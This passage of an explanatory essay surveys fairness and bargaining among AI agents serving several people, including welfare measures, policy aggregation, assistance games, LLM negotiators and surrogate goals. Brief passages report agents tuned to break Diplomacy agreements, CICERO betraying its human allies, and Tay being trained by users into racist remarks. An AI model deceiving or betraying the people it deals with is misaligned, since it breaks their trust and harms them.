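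Most fair methods learn one policy for one set of weights, but members may not have settled their weights when training starts. Siddique and colleagues' agents instead learn a range of policies, and users select one after training by stating their weights. They compared a version without memory, one that remembers past rewards, and one that remembers them and also randomises its actions. In one test, which simulates the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the agent receives a reward for the population density of each species. Memory made the results of this test fairer, and adding randomisation made them fairer still.

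In all three tests, including one with advertisements for seven products, the new agents scored higher on the fairness formula than earlier methods. This is partly expected, because the earlier agents weren't trained to maximise that formula. A more neutral measure is the *hypervolume*, which reflects how good and how varied a set of policies is. The version with memory and randomisation scored 2.91 against 2.82 for the best earlier method in the conservation test, and 24.4 against 17.5 in the resource-gathering test. In the advertising test, the scores of 10.62 and 10.55 were too close to tell which method was better.

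### Choosing a standard of fairness

Nash welfare is one point on a scale that runs from adding returns to looking only at the worst-off member. The *p-mean* of positive returns x₁, …, xₙ is

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest return. For returns of (9, 1), the three measures are 5, 3 and 1. For (4, 4) they are all 4, so (9, 1) scores higher on the average and (4, 4) scores higher on the other two.

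Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, try to spare decision-makers from choosing p in advance. Their algorithm builds a small portfolio of policies so that, whatever value of p someone prefers, one of the policies comes close to the best possible score. It starts with a very low p, finds the best policy for that value, and raises p until that policy might no longer be good enough, then adds another policy.

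One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers by phone and has a limited number of health workers to call them personally. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92% of the best score for every p that Kim and colleagues checked, and a portfolio of seven achieved practically 100%. In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, one policy achieved 71% and a portfolio of four achieved 99.8%, while four random policies averaged 61%. In both tests the algorithm chose from policies that had already been trained, so the percentages are relative to the best of those. Such a portfolio shows staff how each policy treats people of different ages and levels of education, but staff still have to decide whom to favour.

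The measure used to choose a training setting can matter a great deal even when it hardly affects the total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares training settings for groups of agents that learn separately. In Clean Up, a simulated apple harvest with five agents, the setting with the highest total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The setting with the highest Nash welfare, 270, produced 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer. In another harvest game, however, the setting chosen by Nash welfare made the agents equal by reducing how much they produced.

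Members might care about having a say as well as about the results. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a member's *decision share* as the probability that the group chooses one of that member's favourite options, and considers maximising the product of these shares. This doesn't require knowing how strongly anyone feels. But it gives no weight to compromises that are nobody's favourite, so Alice and Bob would toss a coin for the cake even though both would rather cut it in half.

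### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid comparing reward scales by using only the order in which each member ranks the policies, which stays the same if all of Mira's rewards are doubled. An agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies, so they measure a policy's rank by volume instead of counting the policies below it. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. These lists of frequencies form a geometric shape, and a member's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies the member likes no better.

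A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every member ranks it at or above the fraction *q*. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many members there are. The shape's centre of gravity is such a policy, because any flat cut through a convex shape's centre of gravity leaves at least that fraction of the volume on each side. A much higher *q* is often possible, so Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm searches for the highest *q* that a policy can achieve for every member.

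They tested the method on a robot that monitors five warehouses but can inspect only one at a time. In one version, each of five members cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for accidents were on different scales. The results below are averages over ten simulated cases, with each member's return rescaled from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when every member gets the same return.

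| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Highest sum of ranks | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Highest *q* for everyone | 0.019 | 0.536 |

Summing the rewards gave one member almost no weight. However, the test favours methods that use ranks, because Alamdari and colleagues chose the scales at random and then removed them before measuring fairness. If a member's penalties were larger because accidents hurt that member more, ignoring the scale would discard important information.

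Ranks also depend on how we describe the robot's options. Suppose it can cook for Mira or mend the fence for Jon. The rule then gives each job a probability of 1/2. Now suppose we list mending with the left hand and mending with the right hand as separate actions, even though neither Mira nor Jon cares which hand the robot uses. Policies that mostly mend the fence then take up more of the volume, so Mira ranks an even chance of cooking above 75% of policies, while Jon ranks it above only 25%. To make their ranks equal, the rule lowers the probability of cooking to about 29%.

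### Learning what the members want

These methods all assume that the agent receives every member's true reward. In an *assistance game*, a robot doesn't know what a person wants and has to infer it, for example from what the person does. With one person this is a cooperative task, since the person gains from teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people and shows that they then have a reason to mislead the robot.

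If the robot imitates the average of their demonstrations, Mira and Jon can have a reason to exaggerate. If Mira wants it to spend half its time cooking and Jon's demonstration contains no cooking, she should cook for the whole of hers, so that the average is one half. In a test on a grid of 5 by 6 squares, Fickinger and colleagues calculated one person's best demonstration given another's. Honesty was best when the two people's goals overlapped, but exaggeration did better when they had nothing in common.

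A better learning algorithm can't remove this problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any deterministic procedure for making a joint choice among more than two outcomes either lets one participant dictate the outcome or sometimes rewards dishonesty. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that working out the best lie needn't take much computing time. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to train it to make racist remarks.

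Their proposed solution is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose a demonstration is a single choice, and Mira's rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If she demonstrates something other than her favourite, she loses at least 1, and the robot's response can gain her at most 10. If she cares more than ten times as much about her own demonstration as about what the robot does next, she never gains by lying. A smaller personal stake also helps. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of a voter's possible preferences leave room for manipulation if voting affects only the joint decision. If each voter also receives the option they vote for, and this matters as much to them as the joint decision, the fraction falls to a ninth.

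But the robot may not learn enough even from honest demonstrations. If Alice and Bob each take a whole cake whenever they can, the robot never learns that both would be fairly happy with half. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Alice then has to move on to her second choice, and the robot gradually learns her whole ranking. It still doesn't learn how much more she likes one option than the next, so it can't always find the option with the highest total utility, and its guaranteed performance gets worse as the number of options grows.

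## What happens when learning agents negotiate with one another?

So far, a single machine has served all the members, and a designer has told it how to combine their rewards. If Mira and Jon each buy their own robot, the robots have to find the compromise themselves. Each robot learns only from its own reward. Offers, messages and promises are actions like any other, so a robot keeps making offers only if they have brought it more reward.

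Agents that learn this way often miss gains that all of them could have. In Clean Up, the simulated apple harvest, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and agents earn reward for eating apples but not for removing waste. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, explain that each agent therefore does better to eat while somebody else cleans. If they all do this, the apples stop growing. The *prisoner's dilemma* has a similar structure with only two choices. Alice's reward comes first in each cell:

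| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for Bob. They end up with −2 each, although they could have had −1 each.

### Learning to make offers

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pile of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued each kind of item from 0 to 10 and couldn't see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. When the limit was always ten turns, the agent with the last turn to propose could wait and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept. The researchers therefore drew the limit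 at random, between 4 and 10 turns.

In one game there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued a pepper at 8, a cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while the second valued them at 8, 3 and 2. The second agent first asked for four peppers and two cherries, and in the end asked for four peppers and one cherry. That division is worth 37 to the first agent and 35 to the second. The total of 72 is close to the maximum of 77, which they could have reached by swapping the second agent's cherry for the strawberry.

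The agents could also send each other strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and committed them to nothing, which economists call *cheap talk*. Agents that cared only about their own reward never learned to use it. They obtained 87% of the highest possible joint reward with both offers and messages. With messages alone they obtained 75%, about the same as the 77% they got with no communication, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol.

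Cao and colleagues then gave both agents the sum of their rewards, a joint objective with equal weights. The agents had nothing left to bargain over, and messages alone were now enough to reach 99%, compared with 95% without communication. The second agent had learned to describe its values, and a classifier could identify those values from the messages 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might also learn to talk if they met repeatedly and could punish lies. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that another group had similarly poor results with cheap talk between selfish agents in other games.

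An agent that cares about total reward is easy to exploit if its partner doesn't. In another test, one selfish agent learned by playing against a community of ten agents, only one of which cared about total reward. When the selfish agent moved first and could only make offers, it got 81% of its own maximum reward from that partner. When it could recognise its partner, it got 96%.

### Choosing partners

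With more than two agents, each also has to decide whom to work with. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a game modelled on parliaments. Suppose two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs at least 50. Any two parties can form a government, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as the others. The Shapley value, which bases each member's share on what their arrival adds, gives each party a third.

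In the experiment, five agents had weights mostly around 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If everyone on the team accepted, the game ended. If anyone refused, the game either went to another round or ended with no reward for anyone. After 500,000 training games, the agents each earned about 20% of the reward on average. A hand-written bot that divided rewards in proportion to weight earned 17.8% in the same position, and one that used Shapley values earned 18.5%. Both bots were simple, and Bachrach and colleagues accept that a carefully designed one might beat the learning agents.

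The agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values in most games. But when some agents were much stronger than others, the strong ones got less than their Shapley values and the weak ones got more. A small neural network learned to predict Shapley values from examples, so the gap wasn't due to the values being too hard for a network to work out. Giving the agents the values didn't remove the gap either. Bachrach and colleagues think the likelier causes are the rules of the negotiation and the difficulty of learning while the other agents are also changing their behaviour.

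The Shapley value also does not account for practical details that affect bargaining power. In another version of the game, agents had to walk to a meeting place before they could form a team. The strongest agent's share fell sharply when it started farther away, because the others had time to make a deal without it. A fair average can hide very unequal results, since in each game the agents outside the winning team got nothing.

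### Adding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents change one another's incentives by signing contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice could propose a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If only one of them defects, both end up with −1.5. Each is therefore better off cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). Both expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both want to sign.

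The contract leaves agents free to choose their actions and only transfers reward between them. The transfer is automatic, so nobody can break the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that the agents will maximise the sum of their rewards in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, provided that one agent proposes the contract, any other agent can veto it, and its terms can depend on everything that happens. This result is stronger than Pareto optimality. In one of their tests, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars loses 100 for every time step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would lose by letting it pass, so they have no reason to agree unless the ambulance can transfer some of its reward to them.

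The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair split, because the agent that makes the proposal can keep the whole gain. If Alice added a signing fee of 1 to her contract, she would end up with 0 and Bob with −2, which is what he would get by refusing. Letting both of them make proposals isn't a simple fix, since the theorem can fail when more than one agent may propose. Limiting the size of payments would make the results more equal but might lower the total.

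In tests with two, four and eight agents, contracts worked well in simple games, but ordinary training struggled in Clean Up with four or eight agents because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, and then teaching them which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. In principle a single controller can do anything that separate agents can, but it has to choose among all combinations of their actions, which grow exponentially in number with the number of agents. The researchers had to design the form of each contract by hand, for example as a payment for every piece of waste removed.

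*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) added contracts to a much larger game, in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to make progress. The agents had already learned to play without communicating, and the researchers wrote the negotiation procedure themselves. An agent simulates the next turn with and without a possible contract, estimates both sides' chances of winning in each case, and looks for a contract with a high Nash product. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that didn't communicate, and those that could only promise not to attack each other won up to 1.56 times as often.

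These contracts were binding. When Kramár and colleagues let some agents break their contracts, the most effective contract-breakers won two or three times as often as the honest agents. The advantage disappeared when most of the other players responded to a breach by trying to make the offender lose. The researchers then tuned a contract-breaker to play against six such opponents. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements, usually broke one only late in the game, and won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents. Training agents to be honest may be less reliable than punishing them for breaking agreements. *AI Deception* (2023) describes how CICERO, a Diplomacy agent that Meta had trained to be "largely honest and helpful", betrayed its human allies when they were no longer useful to it.

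### When agents have different ideas of fairness

Agents can also fail to cooperate when all of them are trying to be fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train their agents separately and then let them meet. In their simplest example, two players, Alice and Bob, each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

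| Rule | What it recommends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Bach | 5 against 4 |
| Best result for the worse-off | Stravinsky | 2 against 1 |
| Highest product of expected utilities | A fair coin toss | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert |

Both rules are reasonable and treat the players alike. But if Alice's agent follows the first and Bob's follows the second, they go to different concerts every time. The bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky can conflict in the same way. In the café example, Alice would get about 23.6 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and Bob would get 15 under Nash's. If each agent insisted on the rule that favoured its owner, no division of the cake would satisfy both.

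Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs, then matched them with agents from other pairs. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, and agents that had never met usually found it. In the concert game and an unequal coin-collecting game, agents did slightly worse with new partners trained on the same idea of fairness, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. Agents trained without any explicit idea of fairness had the same problem, because some pairs had settled on the Bach concert and others on the Stravinsky. In the coin game, some agents punished a partner for following a different fair rule because they mistook it for cheating.

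To reduce such failures, the researchers gave each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule, the agent picked again at random from its set, and it punished only real cheating. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. However, an agent that accepts two rules will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Flexibility therefore makes a deal more likely but may lead to worse terms, which gives owners a reason to make their agents stubborn. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design avoids this trade-off entirely. Their agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators often don't.

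### Language models as negotiators

Language models are trained on a lot of text about haggling, so they don't have to learn to make offers and promises by trial and error. They reach agreements easily, but often slowly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them on negotiating supply contracts in which both sides have private information, and compared them with ideal bargainers who draw the right conclusions from every offer.

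| | Language models | Ideal bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share left after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The deals were nearly as good as possible, but the extra rounds used up almost a third of the gains. How much this matters in practice depends on how much delay reduces a deal's value.

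Knowing what the other side wants doesn't seem to help models negotiate much better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents their partner's preferences. The agents understood these preferences and considered them early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They offered things the partner wanted without asking for things they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

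The models also made poor use of their alternatives. In Nash's theory, a member with a better disagreement point gets a better deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the quality of each side's alternatives and the time pressure it faced in a sale. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. Models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, the opposite of what they should do according to the theory. Many of the final prices were at one end of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, sold at the maximum of $235,000 in four of the six situations. These were small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

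If models differ in skill, people with weaker agents could lose out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell and how they liked to negotiate, then traded with one another on their behalf. Two of the four markets used only the stronger Opus model, and the other two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part, that the goods sold for over $4,000 in total, and that Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than Haiku agents. Completing more deals doesn't necessarily mean getting better terms, but VPNCentral warns that someone with a weaker agent could get worse terms and still think the deal was fair, and so have no reason to ask for a better agent.

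### Which coalitions do language models form?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, asked whether groups of language models stay together. They call a division into groups *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather join another group or work alone. Such a division doesn't always exist. For example, a weak agent may want to work with a strong agent that prefers to work alone, so the strong agent leaves each time the weak one joins it.

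In 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, the groups were stable in 41.8% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 58.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A prompt that led the agents through evaluating each possible group raised this to 73.2%. According to Guo and colleagues, consistency matters more than good judgement. An agent that always makes the same mistake can still belong to a stable group, while one whose decisions vary keeps destabilizing it. If stability depends on five close decisions and each is consistent 90% of the time, all five are consistent only 59% of the time.

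A stable outcome is also not necessarily a useful one. Guo and colleagues score a group by taking the best member's level in each skill, averaging over the skills, and subtracting a penalty that rises steeply with group size. The members share the result equally. In their worked example with three agents, a pair earns 0.10 per member and the group of three earns 0.02. But by the same formula each agent would earn at least 0.30 alone, so the only stable outcome is for nobody to cooperate.

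A single instruction can change which partners the models choose. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used public records of what governments, companies and other organisations had done to build agents representing them. Thirteen agents committed to 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the United States and China. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Le and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction and don't present it as a finding about how such coalitions emerge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' default assumptions than of whether the two countries could cooperate.

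Even a realistic match can be misleading. In a separate run, the agents made 74 proposals, and seven pairs independently proposed to each other. In one pair, the NVIDIA and Microsoft agents offered to work together on a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did contribute to the programme, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the government, and they hadn't made a deal with each other.

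### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Failed bargaining is especially harmful when the agents have committed themselves to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If both do so before they can check the other's choice, their demands can't both be met. Each could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but this might encourage the other to demand even more.

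The organisation's research agenda focuses on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The usual idea is to make conflict less destructive while the agents bargain as if it were still as bad. Agents using these changes don't have to agree on what is fair, unlike those in the concert game.

One method is a *renegotiation program*. Suppose two AIs are bargaining over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% of the influence while the other demands 80%. Under their original plans, the second would respond to the clash by setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but each program then proposes a less harmful outcome, which they adopt if the proposals match. They might still fight for control, but without the device, which is a bad result that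 both prefer to the original one.

Another method is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Bob might threaten to smash Alice's oven unless she gives him some cake. Alice could negotiate through an agent that cares about a worthless vase exactly as much as the oven. If the vase is slightly easier to smash, Bob will threaten to smash it instead. The agent gives in as often as it would have for the oven, so Bob loses nothing. If the agent refuses and Bob carries out the threat, Alice loses only the vase.

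Making conflict less harmful can make agents greedier. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. Each can demand 40 or 60, and both get nothing if both demand 60. An AI that demands 40 always gets it. If it expects the other to demand 60 half the time, demanding 60 gives it only 30 on average, so it demands 40. Now suppose they agree that if both demand 60, each will get 30. Demanding 60 then gives an AI 45 on average, so both may do it and get 30 each, when they could have had 40. Such an agreement is safe only if it leaves the demands unchanged, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to refuse to take part unless they can be confident of this. It reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions in 2024 under which every agent would choose to take part, but some of their assumptions about what agents believe and can verify may not hold.

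Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. A company might forbid its AI from changing its goals without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. But if the AI couldn't reach a human during a conflict, it would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests a narrow exception for such cases.

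## Should a coalition maximise expected utility at all?

Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum only if the coalition itself ranks lotteries by expected utility. Several writers have argued that a coalition shouldn't do this, mainly because members who want different things may reasonably prefer a coin toss to any definite outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs.

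### A fair chance for the loser

Suppose Alice and Bob equally want the last concert ticket. Whoever gets it has utility 1, and the other has 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* describes a principle of anonymity, by which only the pattern of well-being matters, not who is at which level. The two outcomes are then equally good, so a coin toss has the same expected utility as giving the ticket to Alice. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) objected that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

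This preference violates independence. If it's equally good for Alice or Bob to have the ticket, then independence implies that moving a 50% chance of getting it from Alice to Bob makes things neither better nor worse. Giving Alice the ticket must therefore be as good as tossing a coin for it.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that Diamond's description of the outcomes leaves out how they came about. "Bob loses a fair toss" and "Bob loses because nobody gave him a chance" might count as different outcomes, and then both results of the toss can be better than the direct gift. This makes preferring the toss consistent with expected utility, but the joint objective now depends on how Bob came to lose as well as on what he and Alice get. It is a weighted sum of their utilities only if they themselves care about the procedure.

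Diamond's view has its own difficulty. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, the coalition can give her the ticket or toss again, and the argument for tossing seems as good as before. To avoid tossing forever, the coalition has to treat the first toss as settling the matter, although that toss no longer affects anybody's chances.

### Paperclips, staples and a trusted coin

In Dai's merger of a paperclip maker and a staple maker, the AIs' consent depends on the coin toss. Each AI gets utility 1 if it secures the 60% of the universe it needs, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a successor controlling all their assets would succeed with probability 0.95 if it made paperclips and 0.94 if it made staples, while a war would give each AI a 30% chance of success.

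| Arrangement | Chance of enough paperclips | Chance of enough staples |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 30% |
| Successor that maximises the equally weighted sum | 95% | 0% |
| Fair coin toss over which goal to pursue | 47.5% | 47% |

The successor chooses paperclips because 0.95 is more than 0.94. The staple maker can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the successor always puts everything into whichever goal scores higher. At an exact tie, it would be indifferent between tossing a coin and making paperclips. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be unable to agree on a rational successor but able to agree on an "irrational" one, and that standard decision theory may suit individuals better than groups.

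One reply is that the AIs can toss a trusted coin first and then build a successor that cares only about the winner's goal. This successor maximises expected utility, and both AIs do better than they would in a war. The coin needn't be fair. An AI that expects to win a war 30% of the time should accept any better chance than that, although Dai thought each AI would hold out for close to 50%. Here the staple maker gains from any coin that gives it at least a 32% chance of choosing the goal.

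The reply seems right about the successor, but it doesn't explain why the AIs need the toss. If the weights make the two goals tie, a weighted sum permits the toss but doesn't favour it over simply making paperclips. The toss is necessary only because both AIs have to accept the agreement. Dai's example therefore shows that an agreement may have to specify more than a set of weights, as in the café example, where the weights alone didn't determine the lottery Alice and Bob had chosen.

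In Dai's second example, two AIs with different beliefs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and expect only 1.35 from trying it, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would refuse to merge on these terms. If each AI cares only about what its own guess wins, Critch and Russell's rule avoids the problem, because it uses each AI's own beliefs to evaluate that AI's guess.

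### A cake with linear utilities

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar complaint about an ordinary cake. In the earlier examples half a cake was worth 20 and a whole one 30, so splitting it gave the highest total. Ngo assumes instead that each person's utility is proportional to the amount of cake. If Alice gets a fraction *x*, the weighted sum is

w₁x + w₂(1 − x).

This is largest when whoever has the higher weight, Alice or Bob, gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division has the same score, so a tiny incentive could make the machine take all of Bob's share and give it to Alice. Ngo finds these results unsatisfactory because nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's interests separately.

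But if Alice's utility is proportional to the amount of cake she gets, she has no reason to insist on half of every cake. Suppose that on half of all days the ingredients make either 1.1 cakes to Alice's taste or 1 cake to Bob's, and that on the other days the numbers are reversed. A robot that weights their utilities equally bakes only for Alice on the days that favour her and only for Bob on the others. Each of them gets an average of 0.55 cakes a day, compared with 0.525 if the robot divided the ingredients equally every day. On this view, the robot's indifference to who gets the cake is an advantage, because it lets the robot bake for whoever would get more from that day's ingredients.

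Ngo answers that such arrangements fail when the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. In this example, if Alice's weight is just over 10% higher than Bob's, she gets all the cake every day. The arrangement is less fragile when each extra piece of cake adds less utility than the last. With the earlier utilities, the robot splits the cake whenever neither person's weight is more than twice the other's. The objection is therefore most serious when one member's utility can be exchanged for the other's at a constant rate, as with the ticket, the universe and Ngo's cake.

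### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a theory of rational preference that allows an agent to prefer a lottery to all of its outcomes. He calls it *geometric rationality*. Suppose an agent contains several utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ, none of which goes below zero, and gives them shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. It finds lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

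E_L[U₁]^p₁ × … × E_L[Uₙ]^pₙ ≤ E_M[U₁]^p₁ × … × E_M[Uₙ]^pₙ,

where E_L[U₁] is the expected value of U₁ under lottery L. The agent averages over chance within each utility function, and then takes a geometric average across the functions. (Garrabrant's definition uses a probability distribution over utility functions, so there can be infinitely many.) If one function has the whole share, this is ordinary expected utility. If the shares are equal, the agent ranks lotteries by the product of the members' expected utilities, as Nash's bargaining solution does when disagreement gives everyone zero. Garrabrant's addition is to treat the formula as the preferences of a single agent, which may be a couple or one person with several kinds of desire.

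With equal shares, an option's score is the product of the two agents' expected utilities. Tossing a coin for the concert ticket scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving it to either person scores 1 × 0 = 0. The merged AI chooses between paperclips and staples with equal probability. If Alice gets a fraction x of Ngo's cake, the score is x(1 − x), which is largest when she gets half.

The formula needs a zero point for Alice's utility and one for Bob's, but not a common unit. Suppose we rescale Bob's utility so that no cake counts as 0.5 and a whole cake as 1. His preferences stay the same, but the product becomes x(1 − x/2), which is largest at x = 1, so Alice gets the whole cake. A disagreement point can set the zeros when the members could actually leave the coalition. It is less clear what should set them when the members are desires within one person.

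### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then they learn that Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and would suit Alice about as well as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because the chance of moving to California already gives Bob such a high expected utility.

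The following utilities, with equal shares, produce these choices.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 36.08 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

The last two plans are Atlanta and Boston with the same 80% chance of California mixed into both. Independence requires the couple to rank them the same way as Atlanta and Boston alone, but the order reverses. This happens because a product responds to proportional changes. Without California, choosing Atlanta instead of Boston raises Alice's utility by half and lowers Bob's by three quarters. With an 80% chance of California, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by about 7%.

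### Can someone exploit the couple?

The usual argument for independence is that anyone who violates it is open to a *Dutch book*, a series of deals that each look attractive when offered but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback. A trader charges them a penny to change it to Atlanta, and they accept because 36.08 is more than 35.2. If Bob doesn't get the job, the trader charges another penny to change Atlanta back to Boston, and they accept because 16 is more than 6. They have paid two pennies to end up where they started. If Bob gets the job, they go to California, as they would have anyway, but have lost a penny.

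Garrabrant says the couple would refuse the second deal. They chose Atlanta as part of a policy that also included a large benefit for Bob in California, and they follow that policy even after California becomes impossible. An agent that does this is *updateless*, meaning it follows the policy that looked best beforehand instead of choosing again after learning which possibilities have disappeared. Garrabrant would apply this even if the couple had never discussed a fallback. If Bob lost a firm offer overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed to in advance and do that.

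*On The Independence Axiom* explains why this blocks the Dutch book. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two assumptions about choices over time. The first is that an agent carries out its plans. The second, which decision theorists call consequentialism, is that each choice depends only on what is still possible. The couple can keep the first and drop the second, which Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. They could also use *sophisticated choice*, predicting their later decisions and planning around them. They would foresee that they'd want Boston if the job fell through, so they wouldn't pay the first penny. This also avoids the loss, but leaves them with the plan that scores 35.2 instead of the one that scores 36.08.

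The committed couple may be closer to maximising ordinary expected utility than they seem. As with Nash's solution, the plan with the highest product also maximises a weighted sum, with weights inversely proportional to the members' expected utilities. For the plan that falls back on Atlanta, Alice's weight is 8.2/4.4, or about 1.9 times Bob's. With these weights, Atlanta scores 1.9 × 6 + 1 = 12.4 and Boston scores 11.6, so a couple who adopted them would not want to switch to Boston after losing the job. If California had never been an option, the weights would have been equal and Boston would have scored higher, 8 to 7.

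Once the couple have agreed on a plan, they can therefore carry it out by maximising expected utility with fixed weights. They violate independence only if we also count the bargain that set the weights as one of their preferences. In the ticket example or Dai's universe, they would also need a coin toss, because the right weights only make the options tie.

### Further objections

Some critics would answer Diamond's and Garrabrant's arguments in the same way, by including more in the description of the outcomes. The couple can assign different utilities to "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there never was a job". They can then prefer Boston in one situation and Atlanta in the other without violating independence.

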